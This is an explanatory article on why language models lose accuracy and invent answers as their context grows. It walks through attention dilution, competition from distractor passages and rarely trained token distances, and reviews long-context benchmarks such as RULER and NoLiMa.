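# How language models lose accuracy and invent answers as their context grows

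## What a long context is and how its use is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, based on the text before it. Each answer draws on what the model learned in training and on its context, which is the text that arrives with the request. The context includes the user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the output of any tools the model has called. Early commercial models could take in a few pages of context, and those on sale in late 2026 can take in several novels. Many models nonetheless answer less accurately as the context grows, long before it reaches the limit. Some also answer a question with a specific figure, name or reference that appears nowhere in the text.

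The loss of accuracy is commonly called context rot, a term that dates from June 2025. Workaccount2, a user of the forum Hacker News, complained that models "poison their own context" and suggested the name. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted the comment on his blog on 18 June and credited the user with coining the term. Workaccount2 was describing a long session that fills up with distractions and dead ends, but added that even with good material the decline appears at around 100,000 tokens (roughly 70,000 words) in Gemini 2.5, then Google's leading model. Workaccount2 suggested having the model summarise the session and starting a new one from the summary.

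This was one user's impression, not based on any measurement. The phrase spread quickly, helped by a study from the database company Chroma that used it as a title, and its meaning widened to any fall in performance as the context grows within the model's limit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now uses the phrase in its technical documentation. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. An edition from early in the same year did not include this warning; the only drawback it mentioned was that a window could be too small for a long conversation.

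### Tokens, windows and what fills them

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it equated one million tokens with about 700,000 words, or seven novels. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once.

Context windows have grown fast, as Willison has recorded since 2023 in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*. Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's document assistant NotebookLM, recalled in November 2024 that the team could fit about 1,500 words into the window when it started in the summer of 2022. Gemini 1.0 took 30,720 tokens of input, and its successor took 1,048,576. Claude 2.1 had a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, in December 2023. OpenAI passed a million tokens with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, Anthropic followed with a test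 version of Claude Sonnet 4 that August, and Meta claimed ten million for Llama 4 Scout.

By November 2026, a context window of a million tokens was ordinary. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four current Claude models, from Fable 5.2 down to the cheap Haiku 5.5, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* lists it for Neon. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical website, the rest of the Gemini 4 family and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max have the same window, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol accept 1.05 million tokens. Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, also has a million-token window, according to a Meta post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists up to 256K tokens for the Gemma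 4 family. This matters for the evidence on context rot because many of the most detailed experiments used open-weight models.

The advertised size of a context window usually covers both input and output. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's specification of its September 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that Google's model card for Neon also counts the two together.

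Documents account for much of a long context. When Willison gave Gemini 2.5 the complete code of one of his software projects and a discussion thread, the request came to 202,680 tokens. Conversations grow even without added documents, because each new request includes all the earlier messages and replies. Agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a file reader, fill the window faster still, since the tool descriptions, calls and results all take up room. Models that reason at length before answering also use tokens for that reasoning. Anthropic counts it toward the limit in the turn that produces it and ordinarily drops it from later turns.

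### Running out of window, and losing accuracy inside it

Software can detect when a context outgrows its window. Claude models from the 4.5 generation on accept a request that might exceed the limit, and if the answer reaches it, they stop and return a code that gives the reason. Earlier models reject such a request with an error. Anthropic introduced this error with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as an improvement on "silently truncating" the text. Some chat applications still deliberately drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones, and others replace the early part of a conversation with a summary.

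Users may not notice when software cuts their input. In January 2025 Willison gave about 63,000 tokens of program code to a small Qwen model with a window of one million tokens and asked it to describe all of the code. The answer seemed to cover only the last file. The usage report showed that the model had received only 2,048 tokens, the default limit in Ollama, the program running the model on his computer. Ollama had discarded the rest.

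When a model loses accuracy on text that fits inside its window, no error message appears. The request succeeds, the token counts are as expected, and the answer is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. In 2023, Anthropic tested Claude 2.1 by asking about a single sentence deep inside a long text, and the model scored 27%. The score rose to 98% when Anthropic made the model's reply begin with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The sentence had been inside the window in both cases. Claude 2.1 is an old model, and one test from its developer proves little about other models, but the result shows that a model can have a text in its window and still fail to use it.

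### Attention, the step that selects

To use a sentence, a model must weight it more heavily than the other text in the context. Nearly all current language models assign these weights with some form of attention. As the model prepares the next token, it compares its current position with each token in the context and computes a score, which is high when the two match well. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The resulting weights add up to 1, and the model mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights.

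Call the passage that contains the answer the evidence, and treat it for simplicity as one token with the score $s^*$. Its share, the attention mass, is then

$$a^* = \frac{\exp(s^*)}{\exp(s^*) + \sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Suppose the evidence scores 3 and three other tokens score 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, which total 24.8, and the evidence receives 20.1 / 24.8, or 81% of the attention. Each further token puts another positive term under the line, which is where theories of context rot begin. A real model repeats this calculation in many layers, several times in each, with different scores every time, so a single value of $a^*$ condenses a great many numbers.

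The formula may also explain why missing information is hard to notice. A fact that is not in the context has no token, so it has no score. Harvey Yiyun Fu and colleagues proposed this as a first hypothesis in a 2025 paper that Willison quotes. They had given models a text and a copy with parts removed, and many of the models could not identify what was missing.

### Search before reading

A company's files can exceed even a million-token context window, and long requests cost more than short ones. Many applications therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system divides a collection of documents into passages and finds the ones that best match the user's question. It puts the top few, or the top few hundred, into the context, and the model then answers.

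"Retrieval failure" can refer to two different faults. The search may miss the evidence, in which case the model never receives it and can at best reply that the answer is not available. Or the search may return the evidence, but the model fails to find it in the context. A user can't tell from the reply alone which fault occurred, but an engineer can check whether the evidence was among the passages the search returned.

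Fixing one fault can make the other worse. Having the search return 200 passages instead of 10 makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also gives the model twenty times as many to sort through. Loading the entire collection into a large window removes the search and the risk that it misses evidence, but gives the model the longest possible context.

### One question, five outcomes

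Suppose a company's supply contract with a firm called Halden requires either side to give 60 days' notice to end it. An employee asks a model what the notice period is. The question is easy when the context contains five documents. The employee then asks it again with 500 documents in the context.

The 495 added documents differ in how much trouble they can cause. Canteen menus and travel receipts are neutral filler, which is text unrelated to the question. Contracts with other suppliers are distractors because they resemble the evidence and have their own notice periods, but do not contain the answer. An old draft of the Halden contract with a notice period of 90 days is a worse kind of distractor, called a rival statement, because it gives a different answer to the employee's question.

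The model may still output "60 days". It may instead output "90 days", a real value from the wrong document, or state that the files do not contain the notice period, although they do. If the folder contained neither the Halden contract nor its draft, that last output would be correct and should be credited as abstention, which means stating that an answer is not available instead of giving one. The model may also fabricate an answer, such as "45 days, under clause 12.3", when no document contains that period or that clause. Fabrication can happen whether or not the contract is in the folder.

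A test that records only the share of acceptable replies obscures these differences. The table shows hypothetical results for two systems on 100 such questions, 80 with an answer in the documents and 20 without.

| Outcome | Reply about the notice period | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "60 days" | 50 | 64 |
| Wrong value from another document | "90 days" | 6 | 16 |
| False "not found" | "The files do not give it" (they do) | 25 | 2 |
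| Correct abstention | "The files do not give it" (they do not) | 18 | 4 |
| Fabrication | "45 days, under clause 12.3" | 1 | 14 |

Both systems score 68% if we count correct abstentions along with correct answers, but A gave 7 false answers and B gave 30. An employee who gets "not found" from A will probably spend ten minutes checking the contract, whereas one who gets "45 days" from B may write to Halden without checking.

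The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. Accuracy on the 80 questions whose answer is in the documents is called grounding, and B scores higher on it, 80% to 62.5%. On the 20 questions without an answer, B abstained only 4 times. A test made only of answerable questions would rank B first and would not show how often it answers when it should abstain. A test made only of unanswerable questions would give a perfect score to a useless system that replied "not found" to everything.

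### Points, percentages and thresholds

Researchers report losses in accuracy either in percentage points or as a relative percentage, and do not always say which. A fall from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points, but a relative fall of 25%, because 20 is a quarter of 80. Someone who reads only that accuracy "fell by 25%" from 80% cannot know whether it ended at 60% or 55%. The same drop in points is a larger relative loss when the starting accuracy is lower. A model that falls 20 points from 30% to 10% has lost two thirds of its correct answers.

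The same change in accuracy can be reported in several ways. Claude 2.1's rise from 27% to 98% was a gain of 71 percentage points, or 263% in relative terms, and it cut errors by 97%, from 73 per hundred questions to 2. Percentage points are the safest unit for comparing studies, provided the starting accuracy is also given.

Some researchers prefer to report an effective context length, which is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated accuracy threshold on a stated task. For example, a model might answer 96% of questions correctly at 8,000 tokens, 88% at 64,000 and 79% at 500,000. Among those three lengths, its effective context length is 64,000 tokens if the threshold is 85%, and 8,000 if the threshold is 95%. A harder task would shorten both, but the model's specified context window would still be one million tokens.

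## Theory: why added text can weaken the use of evidence

Two explanations of context rot depend on the fact that every added token increases the denominator of the attention mass $a^*$. The first is dilution, in which thousands of unrelated tokens each take a little attention from the evidence, and these small losses add up. The second is competition, in which a few passages that resemble the evidence take most of the attention. A third explanation is that training texts seldom put a question far from its evidence. All three may be true of the same model, but they call for different remedies, from a new attention formula to tidier documents.

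### Dilution by many weak tokens

As an illustration, suppose that the evidence scores 10 and every neutral token scores 0. The evidence then adds $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, to the denominator, and each neutral token adds 1. With 1,000 neutral tokens, the attention mass is

$$a^* = \frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.96$$

With 32,000 neutral tokens, the evidence gets 41% of the attention. Each neutral token gets less than a fifty-thousandth, but together they get 59%. To keep half of the attention, the evidence must outscore each of $N$ neutral tokens by $\ln N$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 10.4 for 32,000 and 13.8 for a million.

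Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the gap between scores is bounded, the evidence's share of attention shrinks toward zero as the context grows. Softmax is the formula that turns scores into shares of attention. If all scores lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, a distance $\delta$ apart, the evidence gets its largest share when it scores the maximum and everything else scores the minimum. Even then, its share among $n$ tokens is at most $e^{\delta}/n$.

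The proof then shows that scores stay within fixed limits in a standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The vocabulary is finite, so the input values are bounded, and they remain bounded because each layer either averages them or transforms them continuously. The result also requires softmax attention over the whole context, so it does not cover designs that attend only to nearby text or replace softmax. The temperature, a number that divides the scores before the exponential, must also be above zero, because at zero the top-scoring token would get all the attention.

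Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head (a single attention calculation) to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The largest sets were about a thousand times the training length, so this test is much harsher than using a language model within its specified context window.

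The theorem guarantees dispersion at some length, but that length may be far beyond any real context. When Veličković and colleagues gave two small Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across the heads of the 2B model and reached 14.8 in its sharpest head. With a spread of 5.7, one token can receive at most 23% of the attention among 1,000 others, while with 14.8 it could still receive 72% among a million. One head in the 7B model had a spread of 32.7, which is too large for the theorem to limit its attention much at any practical length. An average head therefore disperses early, but a few specialised heads might not disperse at any practical length.

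Low attention does not necessarily produce a wrong answer, either. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, started from Michael Hahn's lemma that changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$, provided that no component of the network reacts abruptly to small changes. They set a transformer's weights by hand to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. It classified every test string correctly at lengths up to 1,000, although its confidence drifted toward 50% as the strings grew longer. The answers stayed correct because the other symbols, by design, contributed exactly nothing.

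Trained networks don't have such clean weights. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of ten symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing. In their explanation, training makes the score gap large enough for the lengths it covers but gives no reason to make it larger. They fixed the problem by multiplying all scores by $\ln n$. A gap of $g$ then becomes $g \ln n$, and since $e^{g \ln n} = n^g$, the weight on evidence with a gap above 1 grows faster than the combined weight of the $n$ neutral tokens. With this change, the networks learned the task perfectly from every training length.

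The same change helped less in a practical task, English-to-Vietnamese translation. After training on sentences of up to 20 tokens, the scaled model scored 12.4 out of 100 on longer sentences, and the ordinary model scored 11.4. Scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths. This suggests that a model can learn to make its attention sharp enough for the lengths it trains on.

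In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), Ken Nakanishi let the model learn the multiplier in front of $\ln n$, which improved performance beyond the training length and helped somewhat even when added after training. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites an analysis by Shi Chen and colleagues that found this kind of scaling necessary to keep attention sharp. But *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that, in a test that hides a password in a long text, the way a model encodes each token's position also made a difference, with or without scaling, so dilution was not the only cause of failure.

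Sharpening attention helps only if the evidence has the highest score. If a distractor scores higher, plain sharpening gives the distractor even more attention. Veličković and colleagues tried lowering the temperature whenever attention became too diffuse, and accuracy at 1,024 items rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

### Competition from a few strong distractors

Return to the illustrative context with 1,000 neutral tokens and add five rivals, each scoring 1 below the evidence. The old draft of the Halden contract, with its notice period of 90 days, could be one of them. Each rival adds $e^9$, or about 8,103, to the denominator, as much as 8,103 neutral tokens:

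$$a^* = \frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026 + 1{,}000 + 5 \times 8{,}103} \approx 0.35$$

Five rivals thus reduce the attention mass more than 31,000 additional neutral tokens do. The first rival reduces it the most, from 0.96 to 0.71, while the fifth reduces it only from 0.40 to 0.35.

Because of this pattern, removing most of the rivals restores only part of the lost attention. With 50 such rivals, the attention mass would be 0.05, and removing 45 of them would raise it only to 0.35. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), Muhan Gao and colleagues similarly conclude from questions over multiple documents that removing 90% of the hard distractors may recover only a fraction of the lost performance. They advise developers to keep such passages out of the context in the first place, even if the search then finds less.

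Length can still matter on this explanation, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close match. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast this risk grows. They assume that the scores of $N$ distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, while the evidence scores at most $\gamma$. As $N$ grows, the average distractor score stays the same, but the highest rises to about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. That is 3.7σ for 1,000 distractors and 4.8σ for 100,000.

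Suppose further that a model needs at least half of the attention on the evidence, and that without it the model is right with a probability of at most $a_0$. Its accuracy then has the upper limit

$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$$

where $\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)$ is the probability that one distractor scores below $\gamma$. Raising it to the power $N$ gives the probability that all of them do. If the evidence scores 4σ and $a_0$ is zero, the limit is 97% for 1,000 distractors, 73% for 10,000 and 4% for 100,000. Here $N$ counts only passages with a real chance of matching the question, so canteen menus would hardly count.

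The required score rises by only 1.1σ as the number of distractors grows from 1,000 to 100,000, but this score is a minimum, because the derivation includes only the strongest distractor and leaves out the combined attention that the others receive. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), Rachit Bansal and colleagues consider a worse case, in which many distractors score nearly as high as the evidence. The lead that the evidence needs then grows logarithmically with context length, as it does with neutral tokens in the dilution example.

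Ghaffari and colleagues tested whether the kind of distractor matters when context length stays the same. They put one record containing the answer among 299 others, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked questions such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*.

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
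| Other kinds of fact from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| The same sentence about other characters | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| The same sentence about characters with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Dilution cannot explain the differences between these rows, because the contexts were about equally long. However, the effect is small and the evidence for it is weak. Claude's 88.9% reflects four wrong answers out of 36 and is the only statistically significant drop. About a third of all requests to Claude failed for technical reasons, which may have removed some of the harder cases. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern, but its server rejected 96% of the requests. The last row also doesn't fit the simple idea that closer resemblance does more harm. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that first names still distinguished the Baratheons, but they did not test this.

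They also tested the bell-curve assumption inside two small open-weight models, using 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences, and the scores did not follow a bell curve in either model. In Llama 3 8B, the strongest of 100 distractors still averaged 2.96 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 3.04 that the formula gives. This agreement is partly luck, because the formula is accurate only for very large $N$. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve actually averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the strongest distractors stood out more than the theory assumes.

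In another of their tests, Gemma 3 4B had to find a secret code in one sentence among 50 others. It was always right when the others were neutral. Accuracy fell to 67% when one of the 50 was a copy of the evidence with a different number, to 33% with two copies and to 7% with five, in 15 trials each. But if the copies differ from the evidence only in the number, nothing in the text identifies the right one, and guessing would give 50%, 33% and 17%. The results show how contradictory sources affect an answer, but they are little help in judging how well the model can find evidence.

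If competition is the problem, removing distractors should help as long as the evidence stays. Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 questions that each required two supporting passages. With all the documents in the context, accuracy was 65% at 32,000 tokens and 57% at 512,000. They also tried running a keyword search first and giving the model only the 16 best matches. At 512,000 tokens, on the questions for which the search kept both passages, accuracy was 71% with the search and 59.5% without it. But the search missed at least one passage in 21% of cases, and overall accuracy rose only to 59%. The search also made the context far shorter, so the gain could have come from less dilution or shorter distances.

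### Distances that training rarely covers

In most open-weight models, the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are as well as on what they mean. A model has to learn from examples how to handle each distance, and examples of long distances are scarce. A text of $L$ tokens contains $L - i$ pairs of tokens at distance $i$. In a training window of 2,048 tokens, neighbouring tokens form 2,047 pairs, and only one pair spans the window. Even if every training text filled the window, distances of 1,024 or more would make up just 25% of the pairs.

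Long distances between tokens are uncommon in training text, partly because most texts are short. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted these distances in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training text. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, training can change the attention at a position by an amount at most proportional to how often that position occurs.

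To test whether this scarcity matters, An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. During training they measured each model's effective length, the longest context in which it could find at least two of four hidden six-digit numbers. The model with the larger window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, whereas the other needed about a trillion. Yet when each model's effective length reached 1,280 tokens, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training. The number of times a distance had occurred in training predicted effective length better than window size did.

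An and colleagues' next experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the distances between tokens but not the text. While the model was answering, they replaced long distances that were rare in training with shorter, more common ones, and kept neighbouring tokens in their proper order. Scores on the four-number test rose by an average of 18 points across seven open-weight models, without any further training. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B also gained more than 10 points on two broader sets of long-context tests. The contexts contained the same tokens and distractors as before, so neither dilution nor competition can by itself explain why those scores were lower without the method.

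All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers that sell models with million-token windows may have added long texts to the training data, but few developers publish their mix of text lengths. The explanation may therefore apply much less to current commercial models than to the ones An and colleagues studied.

The three explanations give different predictions when only one property of the context changes:

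| Explanation | Much more neutral filler, evidence at the same distance | A few rivals, almost the same length | Same text, evidence further from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Gradual loss | Little loss | No loss |
| Competition | Little loss | Large loss | No loss |
| Training distance | No loss | No loss | Loss at rarely trained distances |

Ordinary long documents change all three properties at once, so a fall in accuracy on such documents is compatible with every row.

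### How a smooth decline can look like a cliff

None of these mechanisms requires a particular length at which a model breaks down, but test scores can still drop sharply around one. Suppose a task requires 20 facts from the context, and the answer counts as correct only if the model finds all of them. If it finds each fact independently with probability $p$, it finds all 20 with probability $p^{20}$, so a small drop in $p$ can cause a large drop in the score.

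| Chance of finding each fact | Facts found on average | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |

The chance of finding a single fact has fallen by 9 percentage points, but the score, which requires finding all 20, has fallen by 70. A gradual decline in finding facts can therefore look abrupt in the score. Real misses are probably not independent. If they cluster in a few difficult contexts, the model will find all 20 facts more often than these figures suggest.

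An effective context length can exaggerate a change in the same way. If the threshold is 85%, a model that scores 86% at 64,000 tokens and 84% at 128,000 has an effective length of 64,000 on those two tests, even though its score fell by only two percentage points.

Some sudden drops in accuracy may be real. A model that always outputs its most probable answer keeps answering "60 days" while its confidence in that answer falls from 95% to 51%, then switches once "90 days" becomes more probable. Across many questions, these switches happen at different lengths, so average accuracy falls smoothly unless the gap in probability between the top two answers is similar for a whole set of questions. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) measured such a threshold in a small model, where the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35. Abrupt change is also possible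 in theory. According to *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (2025), Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified model of attention over long contexts has a sharp transition. Distinguishing a real drop from a scoring effect requires partial scores, such as the number of facts found, at closely spaced lengths.

### What the formulas leave out

Every calculation above covers a single head, but a real model has many. One head may give the evidence little attention while another still attends to it strongly. An early layer can also copy a fact to a later position, where the remaining layers can easily access it. The attention mass in a single head does not determine whether errors accumulate across layers or cancel out.

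The scores are not fixed either. Training can widen the gap between the scores of the evidence and those of the other text, and a change of wording like the one that helped Claude 2.1 may do the same. Reasoning at length before answering might help in a similar way, but *Let's (not) just put things in Context* explains why it can fail. If the evidence gets almost no attention, the reasoning tokens contain no information from it, and attending to them later cannot recover it, so at least one reasoning step has to find the evidence first.

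The theories also don't predict how the model will reply. They describe how it could pay less attention to the Halden contract, but not whether it would then give a rival value, wrongly answer "not found" or invent an answer.

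## Tests that lengthen the input around a fixed question

To measure how much accuracy a model loses as its context grows, most testers keep the question and the evidence the same and add text around them, as in the Halden example.

### Finding one sentence among essays

Gregory Kamradt published the best-known version, the needle-in-a-haystack test, in 2023. The tester joins essays by the investor Paul Graham until they reach the desired length, then inserts an unrelated sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth. Kamradt's needle was about San Francisco. The model receives the whole text and a question that only the needle answers. The tester repeats this at other lengths and depths and scores each combination.

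Models soon became very good at the basic needle test. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models and found nearly perfect scores on it. A needle in its version might read "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the question asks for the special magic number for long-context. The model only has to find the words of the question in the text. In the attention formula, the needle probably scores so far above everything else that even a very long stretch of essays takes little attention from it.

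Marzena Karpinska and colleagues list further weaknesses of the test in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024). The needle is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find, and it can hold only one sentence of evidence. Few real tasks resemble the test.

Small changes made the test much harder for Yi-34B, an open-weight model with a window of 200,000 tokens. When Hsieh and colleagues asked for eight needles instead of one, its score fell by about 15 percentage points. When they replaced the essays with other needles, its score fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, and the model often returned a value located near the right one. A high score on the basic test therefore shows little more than that a model can find repeated words, though a low score is still informative.

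### Beginning, middle or end

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They then added 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages without the answer that a search system rated most relevant, and varied where the answer passage appeared among them. The context came to a few thousand tokens.

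Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only that passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages and had to rely on its training. When it received 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the middle, it answered fewer questions correctly than it did with no passages.

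The standard and extended-window versions of a model performed almost identically when the same text fitted into both. In a second test, the model had to look up a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at every length, while several other models again did worst when the identifier was in the middle of the list. Putting the question before the list as well as after it brought models close to perfect on this task, but it hardly changed the results with documents.

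Later tests have not found a consistent effect of position. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the position test at up to 128,000 tokens and found that models favoured the most recent text, and that they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the weakness in the middle to training that does not teach models that important information can appear anywhere in the context. It reports that training Mistral 7B on questions about short segments scattered through contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens largely removed this weakness. In 2025, a test of 18 models with the needle at 11 positions found no notable effect of position. The middle is therefore not always the worst place for evidence, and a developer would need to test the particular model and task.

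### Thirteen tasks and a pass mark

RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues built at Nvidia, tests more than whether a model can find a single sentence. Its 13 tasks include several needle tests and questions about Wikipedia-style passages mixed with irrelevant ones. In another task, the model must follow a chain of assignments, such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and list every variable with that value. In two others, it must find the most common words in a long list. Hsieh and colleagues tested each model on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

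RULER defines effective context length as the longest tested length at which a model's average score exceeds 85.6%. This threshold is what Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Claimed window | 4K | 32K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% | 64K |
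| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 96.9% | 94.1% | 53.7% | 32K |
| Phi-3 medium | 128K | 93.3% | 86.8% | 46.1% | 32K |
| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 1M | 95.1% | 85.4% | 72.1% | 16K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3% | 69.1% | 65.0% | below 4K |

The first four models' scores start within half a point of each other and end more than 40 points apart. All 17 models were advertised with context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed the threshold at that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 2.3 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, so a large loss was avoidable even in 2024.

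The effective lengths are less reliable than the scores they are based on. GradientAI's model missed the threshold at 32,000 tokens by 0.2 points, so its effective length is half that of Phi-3 medium, even though it outscored Phi-3 medium by 26 points at 128,000. LWM has no effective length within the tested range because it scored below the threshold even at the shortest length, although it lost fewer points than most models as the input grew.

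RULER also compared LWM models trained on different lengths. Accuracy fell gradually, almost in a straight line with each doubling of the input, up to the trained length, then dropped abruptly. DBRX, with a claimed window of 32,000 tokens, likewise fell from 63.1% at that length to 2.4% at 64,000. Accuracy could also fall steeply inside the window. Llama 3.1 70B lost 22 points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

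Longer inputs changed the kind of wrong answers as well as their number. At 128,000 tokens, over 80% of Yi-34B's output on one word-counting task was a copy of the worked example in its instructions, which never happened with short inputs. On the document questions, its accuracy approached the level it reached with no documents, and some of its answers were unrelated to the question. Hsieh and colleagues supplied the opening words of each answer to stop models from refusing, so RULER can count wrong answers but gives models little chance to reply "not found", rightly or wrongly.

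Small models still lose accuracy on such tasks. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score on a set of document questions from RULER fell from 85.2% at 4,000 tokens to 69.8% at 64,000.

### When question and evidence share few words

An employee who asks how soon the company can leave its contract with Halden may need a clause that contains neither "leave" nor "soon". *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a needle test for this situation. In one example, the model must say which character has been to Helsinki. The needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", so the model must know that the museum is in Helsinki.

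At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, but its score still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Reasoning before answering helped but did not prevent the decline. On the ten hardest pairs of question and needle, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

Two further experiments support the view that matching words make ordinary needle tests easy. When the question named the museum itself, Llama 3.3 70B found the needle almost every time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the text also contained an irrelevant sentence with the question's key word, scores fell further. The competition explanation predicts both results, since words shared with the question can point the model to the wrong sentence as well as the right one.

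NoLiMa defines effective context length as the greatest length at which a model keeps at least 85% of its own short-text score. GPT-4o's was 8,000 tokens. RULER uses a fixed threshold instead, so effective lengths from the two tests are not comparable. For example, LWM failed RULER's threshold at every length, but the same scores would give it an effective length of 16,000 tokens if it only had to keep 85% of its score at 4,000 tokens.

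Newer results for small models show how much depends on the task. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* gives scores on both kinds of question for the same two models:

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER questions | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER questions | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
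| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

As the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, both models lost 11 or 12% of their correct answers on RULER. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-4B lost 87%. In the same work, An and colleagues' method, which replaces rarely trained distances with familiar ones, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 26.7%, but Qwen3-4B's only from 4.0% to 7.9%. Unfamiliar distances may therefore explain a fair part of Qwen2.5-7B's loss but little of Qwen3-4B's.

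Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which helped spread the term, varies how much wording the question shares with the passage that answers it. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Chroma sells a database for retrieving documents, which is worth more if models handle long contexts badly, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

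Chroma wrote one question about Graham's essays and one about a collection of research papers. For each question, it wrote eight needles that answered the question but varied in how similar their wording was to it. It measured this similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The needles scored between 0.445 and 0.829, where 1 is the highest possible score. Chroma also searched the surrounding text to make sure that nothing else answered the question.

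On short inputs, the better models found even the needles least similar to the question, so the questions themselves were not too difficult. As the input grew, accuracy fell for all needles, and it fell faster for those less similar to the question. Most of the results appear only as charts, so the size of the losses is hard to state precisely.

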